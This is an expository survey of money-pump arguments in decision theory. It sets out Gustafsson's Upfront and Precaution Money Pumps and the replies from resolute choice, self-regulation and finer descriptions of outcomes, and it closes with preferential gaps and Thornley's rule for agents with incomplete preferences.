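Schick was right that the standard pump does not work on an agent that knows the offers and uses backward induction, so it cannot show that cyclic preferences are irrational for such an agent. But his objection fails against the Upfront Money Pump, where the agent pays because it looks ahead. Gustafsson (2024) restates the case against the objection in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*. He notes that this point has been slow to catch on, citing books from 2020 and 2022.

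The Upfront Money Pump does not work on everyone. A myopic candidate would refuse to pay $20 for a contract he already has, refuse B because he prefers A, and then take C because he prefers it to A. A naive candidate who follows the Uncovered-Choice Rule would also refuse to pay, since the rule excludes A−, and would end with B or C. The table compares the three pumps for a candidate who starts with A. For the repeated offers, it assumes that a candidate who uses backward induction would still trust himself after a mistake.

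| How he chooses | Standard pump | Repeated offers | Upfront Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic choice | Pays for A | Pays for A | Ends with C |
| Naive choice | May pay for A | May pay for A | Ends with B or C |
| Backward induction | Ends with C | Pays for A | Pays for A |

A dean who wants the candidate's money must therefore know something about how the candidate makes decisions. If he uses the wrong pump, he may give away C in exchange for A and earn nothing. This makes exploitation harder in practice, but it does not count against the philosophical argument, which requires only that each such agent be exploitable in some possible situation.

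The Upfront Money Pump also requires the candidate to believe what the dean has told him. If the dean asked for $20 to let him keep A and said nothing about B or C, the candidate would have no reason to pay. He would also have less reason to pay if he suspected that the dean would not offer B, or would make more offers after taking the money.

The standard pump may still work on an agent who does not know the offers in advance, because he cannot use backward induction on offers he does not expect. But a loss caused by this ignorance does not count against his preferences. Gustafsson mentions an alternative to the foreknowledge requirement, which Briggs proposed in 2010. It requires that the exploiter behave as the agent expects, whether or not the exploiter knows more.

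John Cantwell devised a pump that does not depend on backward induction. Using the contracts with a charge of $20, the candidate first chooses one of three pairs, and then chooses one contract from that pair:

- A− or B
- B− or C
- C− or A

In each pair, he would choose the contract with the payment, so whichever pair he picks, he pays $20 for a contract that was free in another pair. Predicting his later choices cannot help him avoid this.

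But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that this is exploitation. A candidate who starts with A and ends with C− prefers his new contract to his original one. The dean had to give up C to get his $20, and may be worse off. So Cantwell's pump applies to agents that do not use backward induction, but it doesn't guarantee that they pay for what they already had.

Other agents look ahead without following backward induction. A resolute candidate, who keeps to a plan he has adopted, could decide at the start to refuse all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump. He would then have to turn down C when the dean offered it, even though he prefers C to A.

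## Whether remembering past offers or keeping to a plan is an escape

In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate can keep contract A for free only if he turns down C at the dean's last offer, even though he prefers C and will face no further choices. People who think he can do this usually say it is because he remembers the offers he has already turned down, or because he has made a plan and intends to keep to it.

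### Decision-Tree Separability

Decision theorists draw a series of offers as a tree that branches at every choice. According to Decision-Tree Separability, whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach. Gustafsson cites the philosopher Ned McClennen for this principle, though McClennen is one of the main critics of the reasoning that depends on it.

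The Upfront Money Pump relies on separability at the last two offers. When the dean offers C, the candidate can end up only with C or A. He prefers C to A, so he would choose C if those had been his only options from the start. Under separability, the other two outcomes he began with no longer matter, so he takes C. When the dean offers B, separability requires the candidate to ignore his earlier chance to pay for A. He compares B with the C he would get later, and takes B. The first offer does not require separability, because there are no past options to ignore.

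The pump fails if separability fails at either of these points. If he would refuse C because of what came before, then refusing every offer would leave him with A. He prefers A to both B and A−, so he would refuse every offer. If he would instead refuse B but still take C, he would again refuse to pay, because he prefers C to A−.

### Resolute choice

McClennen argues that an agent can do better by being resolute than by using backward induction. A resolute agent considers every outcome it could reach, adopts a plan that leads to an acceptable one, and carries the plan out even where it would otherwise choose differently. The candidate has three plans that avoid the payment, and each requires him to refuse one offer he prefers to what he will end up with.

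| Plan | Ends with | What he must refuse despite preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all three offers | A | C |
| Refuse the first two and take C | C | B |
| Refuse the first and take B | B | A− |

The Uncovered-Choice Rule lets a resolute candidate aim for A, B or C but not A−, so he never pays if he follows it. Rabinowicz agrees that resolute agents escape the money pump if the cycle is benign. If it is vicious, no outcome in the set is acceptable, and the agent has no reason to adopt any plan. McClennen avoids this problem by assuming that every set of options contains an acceptable one, but a critic of cyclic preferences need not accept this assumption.

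Rabinowicz also reports Howard Sobel's worry about benign cycles. As an agent becomes convinced it will choose one option, another may start to look better. The candidate might expect to choose A, then find himself drawn to C, and then to B. If this happened with every option, even a resolute agent might be unable to settle on a plan.

### How the candidate would keep to his plan

Gustafsson thinks resolute choice seems plausible only until its defenders explain how it works. He finds six accounts in the literature. Under one, the Conservative Approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This can't help the candidate, who prefers C to A, but it matters for agents with preferential gaps.

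On the most direct account, the candidate refuses C while still preferring it. Gustafsson objects that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of the outcomes should already include everything the candidate cares about, so if he still prefers C, he has no reason left to refuse it. David Gauthier argued in the 1990s that an agent has a reason to follow the plan because doing so gets it something better than it would have had without the plan. The candidate gets A, and without a plan he would have ended with A−. Gustafsson replies that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but at the third offer A− is no longer available and the candidate is choosing between A and C.

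A defender can question whether the candidate prefers C in the relevant sense. On Rabinowicz's account, a preference between two options reflects only which one the agent would judge worth choosing if those were the only two, so it need not settle a choice from a larger set. The candidate could say that by refusing C he completes a choice from four outcomes, in which A was acceptable. To answer him, Gustafsson has to insist that the third offer is a choice between two outcomes, which is what separability says. Gustafsson's objection therefore has little force against someone who already rejects separability.

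McClennen held early on that adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. Once the candidate decides to keep A, he comes to prefer it to B and C, so he no longer wants to accept the later offers. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, because the candidate keeps his money only by giving up his cyclic preferences.

He also objects that this account changes the problem. The candidate can now refuse the first offer in two ways, with or without revising his preferences, and the original tree contains only one. If we can add the option of refusing and revising, we can also suppose that revising takes an effort the candidate considers as bad as losing $30. He would then choose between A for $20, A with that effort, and B, which he would get if he refused without revising. He prefers A for $20, so he pays the dean.

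Rabinowicz considered a similar complaint in 2000 and rejected it. He says the complaint would be fair if adopting a plan and following it were a single decision. But a resolute agent "is not a robot". It could accept each new offer, and it decides each time to keep to its plan. This is a good answer for an agent that keeps its preferences and its freedom to deviate. It is weaker for an agent that must first change its preferences, because that change is an extra step. The answer also doesn't address Gustafsson's first objection.

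The answer does not support a third account, on which adopting the plan removes the ability to deviate from it. Gustafsson finds this account of planning implausible, since a person who has decided to refuse C could still accept it. If the candidate could make himself unable to accept, that would be an additional option at the start, like Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast. The dean's original offers do not include this option, and if we add it, we can again make it too expensive to use. This leaves open whether a programmer could build such a commitment into software.

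In 1997, McClennen suggested that the agent might instead have a *second-order preference*, a preference about how it acts on its other preferences. The candidate would still prefer C to A, but he would also prefer to be steadfast, and this second preference would override the first. Gustafsson replies that the axioms of expected utility theory apply to an agent's overall preferences. If the candidate cares about being steadfast, the description of the outcomes should include that, and a second level of preferences is unnecessary. McClennen thought the right account would probably combine a change in preferences, a loss of options and a second-order preference, but said he had not yet found a version that fully satisfied him.

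### Describing the outcomes more finely

If steadfastness counts as part of an outcome, the candidate can say that his third choice is between getting A after keeping to his plan and getting C after breaking it, rather than simply between A and C, and that he prefers the first. He can treat the payment similarly. He prefers A− to B, but he prefers B to "A− when I could have kept A", so he would refuse to pay the $20. Mark Machina and McClennen both defended versions of this approach.

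Without some limit, these descriptions would excuse any behaviour, and acyclicity would forbid nothing. A candidate who went round the cycle 83 times could say that each return to A was a new outcome, so his preferences never formed a cycle. Gustafsson limits the descriptions with what he calls the *Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference*, under which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

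In John Broome's example of what the principle allows, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he would rather go mountaineering, because staying would make him a coward. Staying at home to avoid Rome and staying at home out of cowardice are different outcomes, and he may reasonably care about the difference. His preferences look cyclic if we describe both simply as staying at home, but they are transitive if we describe them separately.

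Suppose he also prefers mountaineering to staying at home when the only alternative is Rome. His preferences now form a cycle, but nobody could offer him a choice between those two, since adding mountaineering would mean that Rome was no longer the only alternative. Gustafsson replies that a pump is still possible, because the man may care about cowardice but not about which alternative he turned down. The outcome is then "at home without being a coward", which somebody could offer him against mountaineering.

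Machina's best-known case seems to support paying attention to the past. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers giving her the treat to giving it to Benjamin. Machina concludes that it can be rational to take account of possibilities that are no longer open. Gustafsson thinks fairness explains the mother's preference without this conclusion. If Benjamin got the treat after losing the toss, he would get it unfairly, which is a different outcome from getting it fairly.

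The candidate needs a comparable difference between A− and "A− when I could have kept A", but Gustafsson argues that there is none. In the standard pump, the candidate holds B when the dean offers him A−. He has already lost the chance to keep A for free. That loss is a *sunk cost*, one that no present choice can recover, so he should ignore it. He also has no reason to keep to a plan for its own sake. At the third offer of the Upfront Money Pump, his reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed, and merely having decided something in the past gives him no reason to do it now.

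However, the payment in the Upfront Money Pump comes first, before the candidate has lost anything. Gustafsson anticipates this reply and answers that once the candidate has refused to pay, he can no longer pay for A, so a dislike of falling for the pump does not affect his choices at the two later offers. He would take C at the third and therefore B at the second. Since he can predict this at the start, he should already regard A as lost and should not count its loss against A−.

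Defenders can cite Nozick's argument that ignoring sunk costs is not always right, though Gustafsson thinks it has been rebutted. They can also ask why caring about fairness is reasonable but caring about not being somebody's dupe is not. Many people would refuse the dean's $20 charge out of pride and feel no need to apologise for it. Gustafsson admits that his principle puts a substantive limit on what an agent may care about, unlike decision theories that leave this entirely open. The case against cyclic preferences therefore depends partly on a judgement about which concerns are reasonable.

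This is a real weakness in the argument, but it does less to defend cyclic preferences than it may seem to. If the proud candidate is entitled to describe the outcomes more finely, his preferences over them may contain no cycle, in which case he would have avoided the pump by obeying acyclicity.

### Whether rationality requires resoluteness

Rabinowicz treats resoluteness as a form of self-control. People have it in different degrees, can improve it with training, and usually find it easier over short periods than long ones. He thinks it is good to have but denies that rationality requires it. Whether a decision is rational depends on the beliefs and values the person has when making it. If a person can bind their future choices, they should take that into account, but lacking the ability does not make them irrational. Rabinowicz sums this up by calling rationality in action a local rather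 than a global requirement.

He had earlier proposed a compromise called *wise choice*. A wise agent considers only the plans that it expects it would carry out if it adopted them, and picks one with an acceptable outcome. If the candidate knows he would keep to a plan of refusing everything, he can adopt it and keep A. If he knows he lacks this self-control, he can only plan to pay, or to refuse and then take B. Since he prefers A− to B, he pays, as he would if he reasoned by backward induction.

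A little self-control may not be enough. Suppose the candidate can resist his preferences at the second offer but not at the third. He can then also aim for C, by refusing B, but he still can't aim for A. His possible outcomes are A−, B and C, and he prefers C to A−, A− to B, and B to C. The Uncovered-Choice Rule permits all three members of this cycle, so he may still pay.

Rabinowicz compares a person at different times to a family. Suppose a married couple share one contract, A, which either may trade. The wife ranks C first, then A, then B, while the husband prefers B to C. For a fee each time, a dean lets the wife swap A for C, the husband swap C for B, and the wife swap B for A. The couple have paid three times and hold A again, although neither has cyclic preferences. They would do better to coordinate, but Rabinowicz does not think that practical rationality demands it of each spouse.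 He says much the same about one person's earlier and later selves.

The comparison has a weakness that Gustafsson points out in a related argument by Brian Hedden. Hedden compares a money pump to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each act rationally but reach an outcome that both like less than another they could have reached. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players want different things. The candidate's earlier and later selves have the same preferences, and each later self knows what the earlier ones did, so they ought to be able to coordinate. The couple's preferences also differ, so the same reply applies to them. If selves with the same preferences still can't avoid paying the dean, it is natural to blame those preferences.

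The money-pump argument is meant to show that cyclic preferences force an otherwise rational agent to pay. To resist it, a defender of such preferences needs to show only that an agent is *allowed* to be resolute and sometimes can be. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz both deny that an agent has to be resolute, but that doesn't rule out this defense. Rabinowicz's view is compatible with it, and to block it Gustafsson needs his stronger claim that keeping to the plan would itself be irrational or would require different preferences.

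### Self-regulation

Arif Ahmed defends another escape from the money pump in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016). Under his rule, *self-regulation*, an agent avoids, if it can, any move that could lead through permissible choices to an outcome it would have rejected in a direct choice among all the available outcomes. Gustafsson notes that Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden suggested a similar idea in 2001.

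In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate would reject A− in a direct choice because he could have A instead. Self-regulation therefore tells him to refuse to pay. Assuming he goes on to choose between B and C as before, he then takes B when the dean offers it. He pays nothing but ends up with a contract he likes less than A−. Unlike a resolute candidate, he never has to follow a plan against his later preferences. He uses the rule at the first offer, before any options have passed, so separability gives no reason to object to it.

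Gustafsson's main objection is that the earlier argument for paying still applies. The candidate can predict that refusing will get him B, and he prefers A− to B. A rule that requires him to refuse therefore requires him to choose the worse of the two outcomes he can expect.

Ahmed replies first that such agents avoid exploitation even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. This would satisfy a candidate who only wanted to protect his salary, but it does not address Gustafsson's question, which is whether the preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggests that an agent, taking its later choices into account, should pick an option that leads to an outcome it would choose from all those available at the start. Gustafsson thinks this merely restates self-regulation and so assumes what Ahmed needs to prove.

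Gustafsson also uses gambles to design a pump meant to work on self-regulating agents. In the contracts example, the candidate starts with a free ticket that will give him A, B or C, depending on the roll of a die. Before the roll, the dean offers to let him pay $20 for the same ticket. If he refuses, the dean will wait for the result and then offer, for $40, to replace A with C, B with A, or C with B. The candidate would accept any of these swaps, since he still counts a difference of $540 as small and one of $960 as large.

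| Die | Ticket, with no payment or swap | Pays $20 before the roll | Refuses, then swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A − $20 | C − $40 |
| 3 or 4 | B | B − $20 | A − $40 |
| 5 or 6 | C | C − $20 | B − $40 |

Refusing and paying both give him an equal chance of each contract. Refusing costs him $40 and paying costs him $20, so he prefers to pay. But whatever the die shows, he then gets what the free ticket would have given him, less $20.

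Self-regulation can't prevent this. In a direct choice, the candidate would reject both paying and refusing but then swapping, because he prefers the free ticket to either. The rule requires him to avoid such outcomes only if he can. He knows he would accept the swap, so he will end up with one of them whether he pays or refuses at first. The rule therefore forbids neither move, and he pays.

The candidate might still question the comparison between the last two columns. Gustafsson assumes that if two gambles offer the same contracts with the same chances, and one always costs more, a rational agent prefers the cheaper one. But the candidate could compare the columns row by row. He prefers C − $40 to A − $20 if the die shows 1 or 2, and he also prefers the last column in the other two rows. Reasoning this way, he would refuse the first offer and later pay $40, but he would get a contract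 he prefers to the one he drew.

Gustafsson recognizes that the two ways of comparing gambles conflict for anyone with cyclic preferences, and counts this as a further argument against such preferences. Both ways are plausible, and an agent without cyclic preferences can accept both. The candidate can escape the gambling pump by rejecting the first way, but he then prefers paying $40 for a one-in-three chance of each contract to having the same chances for free.

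### Agents with memory

Readers often object that Decision-Tree Separability assumes an agent with no memory. A person who knew that the dean was trying to pump him, they say, would consider the whole series of offers, rule out any outcome in which he paid for what he already had, and remember this decision later.

Under separability, the candidate can remember every offer, what he answered and why. He can use his memory to work out what is coming, for instance by recalling that the dean promised to stop after the third offer. His past may also change what the outcomes are, as the coin toss did for the mother. But if two situations leave him with the same outcomes, separability requires him to choose the same way in both, even if he remembers different histories. If he lost his memory just before the third offer, and somebody told him only that he could have A or C, he would take C. According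 to the principle, a candidate who remembers everything has no better reason to refuse it.

Memory is also less useful against the Upfront Money Pump than the complaint suggests, because the candidate pays at the first offer, before there is anything to remember. If he adopts a policy of never completing a money pump, he will refuse that offer. After that, the policy no longer restricts him, because he can no longer pay for A, so he takes B, as he does under self-regulation. A policy of never trading at all would let him keep A, but it would also make him turn down C even if the dean offered it for free and had no other offers to make.

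In an online discussion of preferential gaps, Gustafsson told someone who had proposed a policy of this kind that the earlier chance to choose A should not concern the agent once it has gone. He also said that the pumps rely on separability, and that a further argument defends separability against such policies. Pointing out that a pump assumes separability therefore doesn't refute his case, but the pump alone can't persuade someone who rejects separability.

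The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* rejects it on the ground that an agent may be *updateless*. Such an agent chooses the policy that looks best from the starting point and follows it whatever happens later. Supporters of updateless choice point to decision problems in which agents do better by choosing this way. An updateless candidate could keep A, but he would need a way to choose among policies whose outcomes he ranks in a cycle, the difficulty Rabinowicz raised for resolute agents. He would also need to answer Gustafsson's question of why a policy chosen earlier should outweigh his preference for C when only A and C are left.

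Johanna Thoma argues that defenders of money pumps use two different standards. Backward induction makes sense if an agent should always aim for what it most prefers among the outcomes still open. But to complain that an agent paid for something it could have had for free is to judge it by the outcomes open at the start. Thoma thinks neither standard can support both parts of the argument. Gustafsson replies that a rational agent can accept both, since they never conflict for anyone whose preferences fit expected utility theory. They do conflict for the candidate, and Gustafsson takes this to show that the candidate's preferences are at fault. A resolute candidate could answer that he accepts only the second standard, by which he was right to turn down C.

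## Intransitive preferences that contain no cycle

The pumps described so far work only on an agent whose strict preferences form a cycle. The Upfront Money Pump, for example, works only if the candidate takes C at the last offer. If he did not prefer C to A, he would not have to make that swap, and he would have no clear reason to pay at the start. These pumps therefore support acyclicity, but not the transitivity that expected utility theory requires.

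### Indifference and gaps

Suppose the candidate still prefers A to B and B to C because of their rank, but no longer prefers C to A. He might be indifferent between A and C because an extra $1,000 exactly makes up for the lower rank. Or he might have a preferential gap, because he cannot say whether $1,000 makes up for it, and $20 more or less would not help him decide. These two cases are labeled "indifferent" and "undecided" in the table, which also includes the coffee drinker who cares only about taste.

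| Agent | Preferences | How they violate transitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent candidate | A ≻ B ≻ C, with C and A equally good | B ≿ C and C ≿ A, but not B ≿ A |
| Coffee drinker | Three lumps ≻ one lump, with two lumps as good as either | One ≿ two and two ≿ three, but not one ≿ three |
| Undecided candidate | A ≻ B ≻ C, with a gap between C and A | A ≿ B and B ≿ C, but not A ≿ C |

The indifferent candidate and the coffee drinker both have a weak kind of cycle. Their three options form a loop in which they rank each option at least as high as the next and strictly prefer at least one to the next. Gustafsson calls the rule against such cycles *Strong Acyclicity*. The undecided candidate obeys it, because he does not rank C at least as high as A.

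Whether a missing preference is indifference or a gap can determine whether the preferences are transitive. If the coffee drinker had a gap between two lumps and each of the other cups, the preferences would be transitive, because transitivity applies only where the agent ranks one option at least as high as another. Philosophers use this fact in the *small improvement argument*. Suppose someone prefers neither A nor C, and still prefers neither after the dean adds $20 to A. If he had been indifferent at first, transitivity would require him to prefer A with the extra money. Since he doesn't, the conclusion is that he has a gap.

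van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that this is one of three possible arguments with the same conclusion. They also argue that such cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and may be one only if the person's preferences are complete after all. In that event he would be indifferent where he seemed to have a gap, and his preferences would have the same pattern as the coffee drinker's.

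### Souring one of the options

Making an option slightly worse can turn indifference into a cycle. To the indifferent candidate, exactly $1,000 in salary makes up for the difference in rank between A and C. If the dean cuts the salary in A by $20, giving A−, the gap between A− and C becomes $1,020, and the candidate prefers C. He still prefers A− to B, because a $520 gap is small to him. His preferences are now A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A−, so if he starts with A−, the Upfront Money Pump works on him.

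The coffee drinker has two indifferences to break, so Gustafsson makes two options slightly worse. Suppose the drinker likes to pay less when two cups taste the same, and would pay more than 10 cents for a cup that tastes noticeably sweeter. A café charges 10 cents for three lumps, 5 cents for two and nothing for one. The drinker prefers three lumps to one for the taste, one to two because it tastes the same and costs less, and two to three for the same reason, so these preferences also form a cycle.

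Both derivations assume that if an agent is indifferent between X and Y, it prefers X to any souring of Y. Gustafsson calls this *Unidimensional IP-Transitivity* and admits that it is a special case of transitivity. If X is as good as Y, and Y is better than its souring Y−, then X is better than Y−. Someone who rejects transitivity may well reject this too. Gustafsson's example is a person who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still indifferent if the trip to Boston costs a dollar.

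He answers that this traveller's indifference behaves like a preferential gap, because a small cost does not disturb it, so a version of his pump against gaps would work on the traveller. The reply is fair, but it means the souring argument persuades people like the traveller only if the argument against gaps also persuades them.

Gustafsson also has a pump for the indifferent candidate that needs a weaker assumption. The candidate starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

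1. He can pay $20 to keep A.
2. If he refuses, he can swap A for B.
3. If he refuses that, he can swap A for C with a $20 bonus.
4. If he refuses that too, he can swap A for C without the bonus, or keep A.

At the last offer, he might accept or refuse. At the third offer, C with the bonus is at least as good as A and better than plain C, so he should take it. At the second, he prefers B to C with the bonus. At the first, he prefers A− to B, so he pays.

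This argument's only assumption about improvements is that improving one of two equally good options does not make it worse than the other, which the traveller can accept. But it also assumes completeness, and that the candidate should take the bonus rather than risk ending up with plain C. It does not work on the coffee drinker, who might find two lumps with a small bonus better than both one lump and three, and would then not give up the bonus for one lump.

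### Three gambles

Gustafsson's other construction keeps the same options but makes them the outcomes of gambles. The dean offers three tickets, and the roll of a die determines which contract each ticket gives.

| Die | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 or 4 | B | C | A |
| 5 or 6 | C | A | B |

The indifferent candidate compares Tickets 1 and 2 row by row. He prefers A to B in the first row and B to C in the second, and is indifferent between C and A in the third. Ticket 1 is never worse and sometimes better, so he prefers it. By the same reasoning, he prefers Ticket 2 to Ticket 3 and Ticket 3 to Ticket 1. The construction also works for the coffee drinker if the tickets give three lumps, one lump and two lumps in place of A, B and C. In every comparison, the drinker then has a strict preference in one row and is indifferent in the other two.

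The tickets form a cycle, so the dean can use the Upfront Money Pump. He could charge the indifferent candidate $20 to keep Ticket 1, payable only if the die shows 1 or 2. The candidate would still prefer Ticket 1 to Ticket 2 in the first two rows and be indifferent in the third, so he would agree to the charge. He would then have a one-in-three chance of paying for a ticket he could have kept for free. If the dean charged the $20 whatever the die showed, the third row would pay C less $20, which is worse than A, so the row-by-row comparison would no longer determine which ticket the candidate prefers.

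This relies on *dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first gamble's outcome is at least as good in every event and better in some event that could happen. Gustafsson says that he can use dominance without assuming what he is trying to prove, because the usual counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to dominance. He concedes that in using it he assumes part of what he later wants to show about independence, another axiom of expected utility theory.

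His defence is open to an objection. Each ticket gives a one-in-three chance of each contract, so a candidate who judged gambles only by their chances would be indifferent between all three tickets, and there would be no cycle. Gustafsson relied on that way of judging gambles in his pump for self-regulating agents, but this argument works only if the candidate gives priority to the row-by-row comparison. The dean could reply by using three events that are not equally likely, so that the tickets offer different chances. The candidate would then need another reason to reject dominance.

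Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts dominance but doubts that the tickets can always be set up. One difficulty is that the coffee drinker might be convinced that the die will never show 1 or 2. The row that favours Ticket 1 over Ticket 2 then no longer matters, and the cycle disappears. The remaining preferences are still intransitive, though Mongin regards them as well behaved. Tickets 1 and 2 now differ only in rows where the drinker is indifferent, so the drinker should be indifferent between them while preferring Ticket 2 to Ticket 3 and Ticket 3 to Ticket 1, which is the same pattern as the indifferent candidate's preferences.

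Mongin's more serious objection is that a person's preferences may depend on which event occurs. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc, Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso a year in advance. The climber will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent condition by then, and equally horrendous if he is in poor condition. He prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair condition, and even then he cannot tell either from Monte Rosa, whose height is in between. If the tickets depend on his condition, he has a strict preference in only one event, which is not enough for three tickets to form a cycle.

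Mongin argues that using a roulette wheel instead of the climber's condition would not solve the problem. The climber's condition would still be uncertain whichever colour came up, so the climber would not have one definite set of preferences for each colour. Mongin concludes that Gustafsson's construction is valid but limited, and perhaps no more economical than Schumm's 1987 construction, which needed nine objects and an agent who ranked them intransitively in three separate respects.

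This objection matters less if a money-pump argument needs only one possible situation in which the agent pays, as Gustafsson holds in his book. The climber could be offered the tickets on the morning of the climb, when he knows that he is in fair condition and only the wheel is uncertain. If he still had the same intransitive preferences, the three tickets would form a cycle.

### A pump for gaps that costs two pennies

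Neither construction applies to the undecided candidate. Souring A does not give him a preference between A and C, because his gap is insensitive to small changes. The tickets do not help either, because in one row of each comparison he ranks neither contract at least as high as the other.

In an online debate about preferential gaps, someone proposed a different pump for preferences like his. Applied to the contracts, the dean first lets the candidate choose between A and C. Since he prefers neither, he might choose C. The dean then offers him B for a penny, and he accepts because he prefers B to C. Finally, the dean offers him A for another penny, and he accepts again. He has paid two pennies for A, which he could have chosen for free at the start.

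Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who doubts that money pumps show advanced AI will have complete preferences, replied that backward induction blocks this. A candidate who knows all the offers can see that he would buy B if he had C, and would buy A if he had B. Choosing C would therefore leave him with A less two pennies. He prefers A to that, so he chooses A at the start and pays nothing.

This reply skips a step. When the candidate has C and the dean offers him B, the candidate knows that he would go on to buy A, so he is comparing C with A less two pennies. He has a gap between those as well, so he might keep C. He therefore can't use backward induction to work out exactly where choosing C would lead. He can still avoid the loss without acting against his preferences, either by choosing A or by choosing C and keeping it. But his preferences also allow him to choose C and then pay twice.

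The person who proposed the pump then changed it slightly, so that choosing A at the start also cost a penny. A candidate who expected to pay two pennies if he chose C would now pay one to choose A. Yet if the dean offered only A or C, both free and with no later choices, the candidate might well choose C. He would apparently be paying to avoid having more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the candidate does not end up with anything he likes less than another available outcome.

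### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

Gustafsson calls a money pump *forcing* if, given the agent's preferences, rationality requires every step towards the loss. He calls it *non-forcing* if no step is irrational but the agent could rationally have chosen differently at some point. The Upfront Money Pump is forcing for an agent with cyclic preferences who uses backward induction, while the penny pump is non-forcing.

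The simplest pump for gaps, which Ruth Chang described in 1997, is also non-forcing. It requires only the candidate's gap between A and C. The dean offers C in exchange for A, and then A− in exchange for C. The candidate has no preference between the two contracts in either trade, so he might accept both trades and end up with A− when he could have kept A.

He might also stop at C, and then the dean has given up C for A and earned nothing. This makes the pump a poor way to make money and, more importantly, weak evidence against the candidate's preferences. A candidate with cyclic preferences can avoid paying in the Upfront Money Pump only by choosing something he likes less than an alternative. The undecided candidate can avoid paying by choosing carefully between two permissible options, so one could blame his loss on carelessness. Gustafsson's general principle, that rational preferences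 never force anyone to break a requirement of rationality, does not apply here, because he can avoid paying without breaking one.

A variation of this pump removes one way of avoiding it. The dean first asks the candidate to choose between two pairs of contracts, A− or C, and A or C−, where C− is C with $20 less salary. Whichever pair he picks, he might then choose the contract with the reduced salary, even though the other pair offered the same contract without the reduction. But he might also choose C, so this pump has the same weaknesses.

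### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson wants a pump that forces the undecided candidate to pay. He begins by arguing that the candidate should not accept even the first trade in Chang's pump. His argument has four steps:

- Swapping A for C and then C for A− is an irrational series of choices, because the candidate could have kept A and knew it.
- If a series of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. Gustafsson calls this the *Principle of Rational Decomposition*.
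- Taking A− instead of C is not irrational, because the candidate prefers neither, and under Decision-Tree Separability the A he gave up no longer matters. The irrational choice must therefore be the first one.
- Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Swapping A for C is therefore irrational even if the candidate would then have kept C.

The resulting rule, *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*, applies when an agent can take something now or go on to a further choice. The agent should take it now if the further choice might leave the agent with a soured version of it and offers nothing the agent prefers to it.

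A cautious candidate is safe from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson's *Precaution Money Pump* turns this caution against him. The candidate starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. He can pay $20 to keep A.
2. If he refuses, he can pay $40 to keep A.
3. If he refuses that, he can swap A for C.
4. If he refuses that too, he can swap A for C−, or keep A.

Suppose that differences of up to $40 leave his gap between A and C unchanged. At the last offer, he might take C− or keep A. At the third, he can take C for certain. Refusing might leave him with C− and could not get him anything he prefers to C, so if he is cautious he takes C. His choice at the second offer is therefore between paying $40 for A and getting C, and because he has a gap between those, he might pay. At the first offer, refusing might lead to his paying $40 and could not lead to anything he prefers to paying $20.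 If he is cautious, he therefore pays $20 at once, although he could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson shows by contradiction, much as for the Upfront Money Pump, that this reasoning does not require the candidate to trust his own rationality after an irrational choice. If small payments leave the candidate's preferences unchanged, the dean could also ask for a large sum at the start. A candidate who refused would face the same series of offers many times, with gradually smaller payments.

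The pump relies on several premises that the Upfront Money Pump does not. One is that gaps are symmetrical, meaning that if a small cut in A's salary leaves the gap unchanged, some small cut in C's must too. This seems reasonable for most choices. The other premises are the steps leading to the rule of caution, and the most controversial of these is Rational Decomposition.

In 2012, Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to the principle that an irrational series of choices must include an irrational choice. Suppose someone who has A is torn between two complete rankings. One puts C first, then A, then A−, and the other puts A first, then A−, then C. Swapping A for C is acceptable on the first ranking, and swapping C for A− is acceptable on the second. But ending with A− is worse than keeping A on both rankings, so the series is irrational even though each choice seems acceptable.

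Gustafsson answers that a candidate who finds the first swap acceptable must be ignoring the second. Rabinowicz then suggests that the candidate might be mistakenly confident that he would keep C. Gustafsson replies that a rule against the whole series is of no practical use if it never requires the candidate to do something different at any particular moment. This is a reasonable demand on a rule meant to guide choices, but a person can follow a rule against the whole series by remembering what he has already turned down and ruling out certain choices because of it.

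### A rule for agents with gaps

Thornley proposes a rule of this kind, under which an agent that has turned down an option will not later choose anything it likes less than that option. In Chang's pump, a candidate who has given up A for C will refuse A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, he can refuse to pay $20, and the rule then stops him from paying $40. If he takes C, the series ends. If he refuses C, the rule stops him from taking C−, so he keeps A. He therefore never pays, whether he ends up with A or C.

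A resolute candidate with cyclic preferences had to turn down C even though he preferred it to what he had. Thornley argues that an agent with gaps never has to do this, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows the offers and looks ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. Suppose it prefers X to Y, so the rule requires it to choose Z, but it prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, it also prefers X to Z, so if it had looked ahead, it would not have turned X down.

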